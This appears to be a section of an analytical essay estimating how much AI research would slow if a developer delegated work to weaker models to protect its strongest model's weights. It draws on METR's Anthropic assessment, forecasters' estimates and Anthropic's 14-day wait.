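Using the formula to calculate the loss of speed requires an estimate of the loss of labour. The most direct evidence for that estimate is *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each person had eight hours of active work to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

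By that measure, people with the older model supplied 55% as much labour, and the formula gives 72% of the original pace. This was a pilot with one task and an easily measured goal. It also overstates how much research would slow if a stronger model delegated to one this much weaker, because the people using Opus 4.6 had no stronger model to plan or check their work.

Staff estimates suggest a larger loss. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) mentions informal reports from Anthropic staff of a roughly twelvefold gain from internal models. The median in the March poll was fourfold. If both figures were accurate and measured the same thing, going back to the March model would cut labour to a third and software progress to 55%. But people tend to overestimate such gains and may have been answering different questions.

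Running more copies of the weaker models doesn't fully replace the lost labour. Greenblatt considers multiplying the number of staff much less useful than multiplying their speed by the same factor. If one person needs a day to understand a result, ten people still need a day, so a developer can't cancel the delays of delegation just by starting more tasks. If all research labour slowed as much as the median long programming task did in *Delegent*, from 25 minutes to 38, software progress would fall to 79% of its original rate. The real effect should be smaller, since researchers spend much of their time waiting for training runs that take equally long whichever model launched them.

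#### Lost months against stolen months

A developer can compare this loss with the expected benefit of preventing theft. In the earlier example, cutting the strongest model's copies from 37 to 21 lowered the chance of theft from 25% to 19%, and stealing the model saved a rival six months. The cut therefore reduced the rival's expected gain by about 11 days. If those chances cover a year, delegation is worthwhile only if it slows research by less than 3%, which means losing no more than about 5% of effective labour. Cutting labour by a fifth would lose 1.4 months of research progress a year.

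This comparison leaves out what criminals or hostile states might do with stolen weights, and a developer worried about that should accept a larger delay. The calculation also counts only the benefit of fewer copies. If delegation let the developer tighten the limit on data leaving the weight enclave, the chance of theft could fall by much more than six percentage points.

### METR's measurements inside Anthropic

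If AI barely speeds up research, using a weaker AI workforce would slow research only a little. The best public evidence that AI speeds up research a great deal is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, and did about as much work as two and a half full-time employees would have done in that time. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mainly to analyse the data.

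METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. The scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The speedup was easier to see with unreleased models included than in public models alone.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the choices made in the analysis, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

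METR is confident that growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and that other causes mattered more in late 2025. Readers cannot check the 80% because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to weigh it.

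Suppose that 80% of the extra speed comes from AI. Without AI, the pace would fall from 1.9 to about 1.2, or 62% of its present level. A weaker workforce that lost half of AI's contribution would leave the pace at 81% of its present level. These percentages are for overall progress as measured by the index, so they are not directly comparable with those for software progress alone.

The result surprised forecasters, including Greenblatt, who devised the formula. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. His low forecast doesn't discredit the exponents, since he may have underestimated the gain in labour, but it is a reason to treat any single forecast with caution.

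#### How much of the credit belongs to chips

Karthik Tadepalli objected that METR's 80% figure includes gains that come from extra chips rather than from AI. If AI makes researchers several times more productive, each additional experiment becomes more valuable, so a sensible company would also use more compute for experiments. METR ruled out growth in the compute used for training runs, but a company can expand its experiments without enlarging its final training runs.

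Suppose AI increases labour and the company increases experiment compute by the same factor. With Greenblatt's exponents, labour then accounts for 55% of their combined effect and compute for 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute, leaving 20% unexplained. Tadepalli therefore puts AI's share below half, but he doesn't put compute's share above half.

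His calculation assumes that a company can get more chips at a constant cost. In practice, it may have to take them from training or from paying customers, and it gives up more with each additional chip. Tadepalli finds that AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of each additional unit of compute rose about 2.5 times with every doubling of compute, which he considers too steep to be likely. He also suggests that METR may have counted the extra chips as part of AI's effect, on the grounds that they were useful only once AI could write enough code to run on them. If so, the two sides disagree mostly about whether to credit AI with the gains from those chips.

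How much speed a developer would lose by using weaker workers depends on how the extra speed is divided between AI and compute. If AI supplied 44% of it, losing half of AI's contribution would leave overall progress at 90% of its present pace, rather than 81%, as long as the experiment chips stayed busy. But weaker workers might produce fewer experiments worth running, and some chips would then do less useful work. The developer would lose part of compute's contribution too, and the result would be closer to METR's figure.

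Tadepalli's account also implies that the chips freed by delegation are more valuable, and that a developer with plenty of good ideas but too few chips to test them would lose the least by switching to weaker workers.

### How much speed-up it takes to double progress

Forecasters also disagree about how strongly progress responds to labour. One way to compare their views is by how much they think AI must speed up researchers to double the pace of progress.

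Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its assessment, starts from a doubling in the pace of overall capability progress. Part of that progress comes from growth in training runs, which has not sped up, so software progress must be two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, and compute has not grown faster than before, labour must have risen by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. She suspects the increase is now about tenfold, because the easy ideas get used up and the remaining ones are harder.

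Thomas Kwa, in a note for METR (2026), guesses that research and development would run twice as fast if researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. Greenblatt's model gives a figure of 5.3 times, and he understands the AI Futures Project's model to give about eight. Anthropic suggested in its report on Mythos Preview that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it saw then, which taken literally means a 40-fold gain.

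The last column of the table shows a simple power law fitted to each estimate. The forecasters define progress in slightly different ways, so the estimates are only roughly comparable.

| Estimate | Speed-up of labour needed to double progress | Pace if labour halves |
|---|---|---|
| METR (Kwa) | 3.5 | 68% |
| Cotra, before ideas got harder | 4 to 9 | 71–80% |
| Redwood Research (Greenblatt) | 5.3 | 75% |
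| AI Futures Project, as Greenblatt understands it | about 8 | 79% |
| Anthropic, taken literally | about 40 | 88% |

The higher the required speed-up, the less a company suffers from losing labour. Anthropic's figure now looks too high, because Cotra reads METR's assessment as showing that progress has already roughly doubled, while staff informally report about a twelvefold gain.

All these estimates describe the pace of research at one moment, and the loss could shrink or grow over several years. A developer that does less research now uses up fewer easy ideas, so some of the lost progress is easier to recover later. But it also gets its next model later, and that model would have sped up the following round of research. Cotra expects the gains from better models to compound. If she is right, a 12% slowdown this year would leave the developer more than 1.4 months behind by the end of next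 year.

### Coding and choosing experiments

Greenblatt's formula treats labour as a single quantity, but delegation affects different kinds of research work differently. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI tools, mostly by directing and reviewing Claude's work instead of typing code. The company said the figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. METR's Kwa explains that the value of the extra code depends on how important code is relative to a researcher's other work.

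Suppose coding has a weight of one third in research labour, so that eight times as much code doubles labour. If weaker models halved the company's coding capacity but the strongest model still handled everything else, labour would fall by only about a fifth, and software progress would run at 88% of its usual speed. If weaker models halved capacity for all research work, it would run at 68%.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, separates the two skills more sharply. Its model first combines coding labour and experiment compute into a rate of running experiments. It then multiplies that rate by research taste, the skill of choosing useful experiments and interpreting them:

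software progress is proportional to research taste × rate of running experiments

Research taste affects every experiment, so halving it halves progress no matter how many coders or chips the company has. Halving the coding labour reduces the rate of experiments by less than half, because the company still has the same number of chips. By this reasoning, the strongest model should choose the experiments.

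*TasteVal* found that a team led by Opus 4.8 needed 2.7 times as much experimental computing as one led by Opus 5.5 to reach the same score. In Greenblatt's formula, dividing compute by 2.7 lowers progress to 64% of its original rate, a larger loss than halving all the labour would cause. If the extra experiments also needed 2.7 times as much coding, progress would fall to 37%. Jaffe and Sherburn's estimates have wide margins of error, but even the smaller loss is far greater than the loss from using modestly weaker coders.

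Anthropic's researchers describe a similar situation. Tadepalli quotes one who told METR that they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". Others said that AI let them try many more ideas at once. If code is plentiful, a somewhat slower coder delays research only a little, but a poorly chosen experiment still wastes scarce chips.

Mistakes by weaker models can waste compute as well as coding work. If they ruin a fifth of the experiments, the company loses a fifth of both, and progress falls by 20%. If the weaker models are a fifth slower but make no more mistakes than the strongest model, progress falls by at most 12%. The strongest model should therefore check an experiment's design and code before a run that uses a lot of compute, even when weaker models write the code.

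The two skills are also harder to separate in practice than in the formula. A lead chooses its next experiment based on what its workers tell it about the last one, so weak workers can effectively lower its taste by overlooking a crash or reporting the wrong run. The strongest model would need to read some results itself, which would add to its work.

### Fourteen days with an older model

Anthropic's 14-day wait is the closest thing to a public trial of a weaker research workforce. For the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Anthropic can still test the new model or use it for safety research during that time.

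If relying on an older model halves effective labour, research runs at 68% of its potential speed during the wait, so each wait loses about four and a half days of software progress. Häggström, who thinks the wait is far too short, supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI began to improve itself rapidly. With one wait per generation, the total loss would be a little under four weeks.

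Lifland gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project's model. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid AI progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The simple calculation gives a result close to the four-week figure, but this may be a coincidence because the two models make different assumptions.

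The project estimates that a rule with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed for legislation would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of very wide ranges, and they assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

During the wait, the older model does everything, including choosing the experiments, so each day should set research back more than a day of delegation with the strongest model as lead. But the wait ends after two weeks, while delegation would continue. A developer that permanently lost a fifth of its effective labour would fall 1.4 months behind in a year, which is further than six waits would set it back.

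The wait also protects the weights much less, because it removes the research copies of the new model for only 14 days, while the copies for testing, safety work and further training remain throughout.

The trial could still provide the missing measurement. The same staff, with the same chips and projects, would use the older model on day 14 and the new one on day 15. Anthropic could compare the weeks before and after the switch by how many experiments the staff finished, how often they had to repeat one, and how much their training methods improved. Anthropic would learn little from one switch, because research output varies widely from week to week, but several would give a better estimate than any of the exponents above. It could learn more by letting some teams use the new model as a lead from the first day, although that would break its rule.

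Anthropic's decision to delay its next pretraining run by at least six weeks is a separate measure from using weaker models for research. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's model puts the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities at a median of only two to three days, which the project thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues in the meantime and the later run can use whatever the researchers find. Delegating research to weaker models slows the research itself, so the two-to-three-day estimate is not a guide to how much time that would lose.
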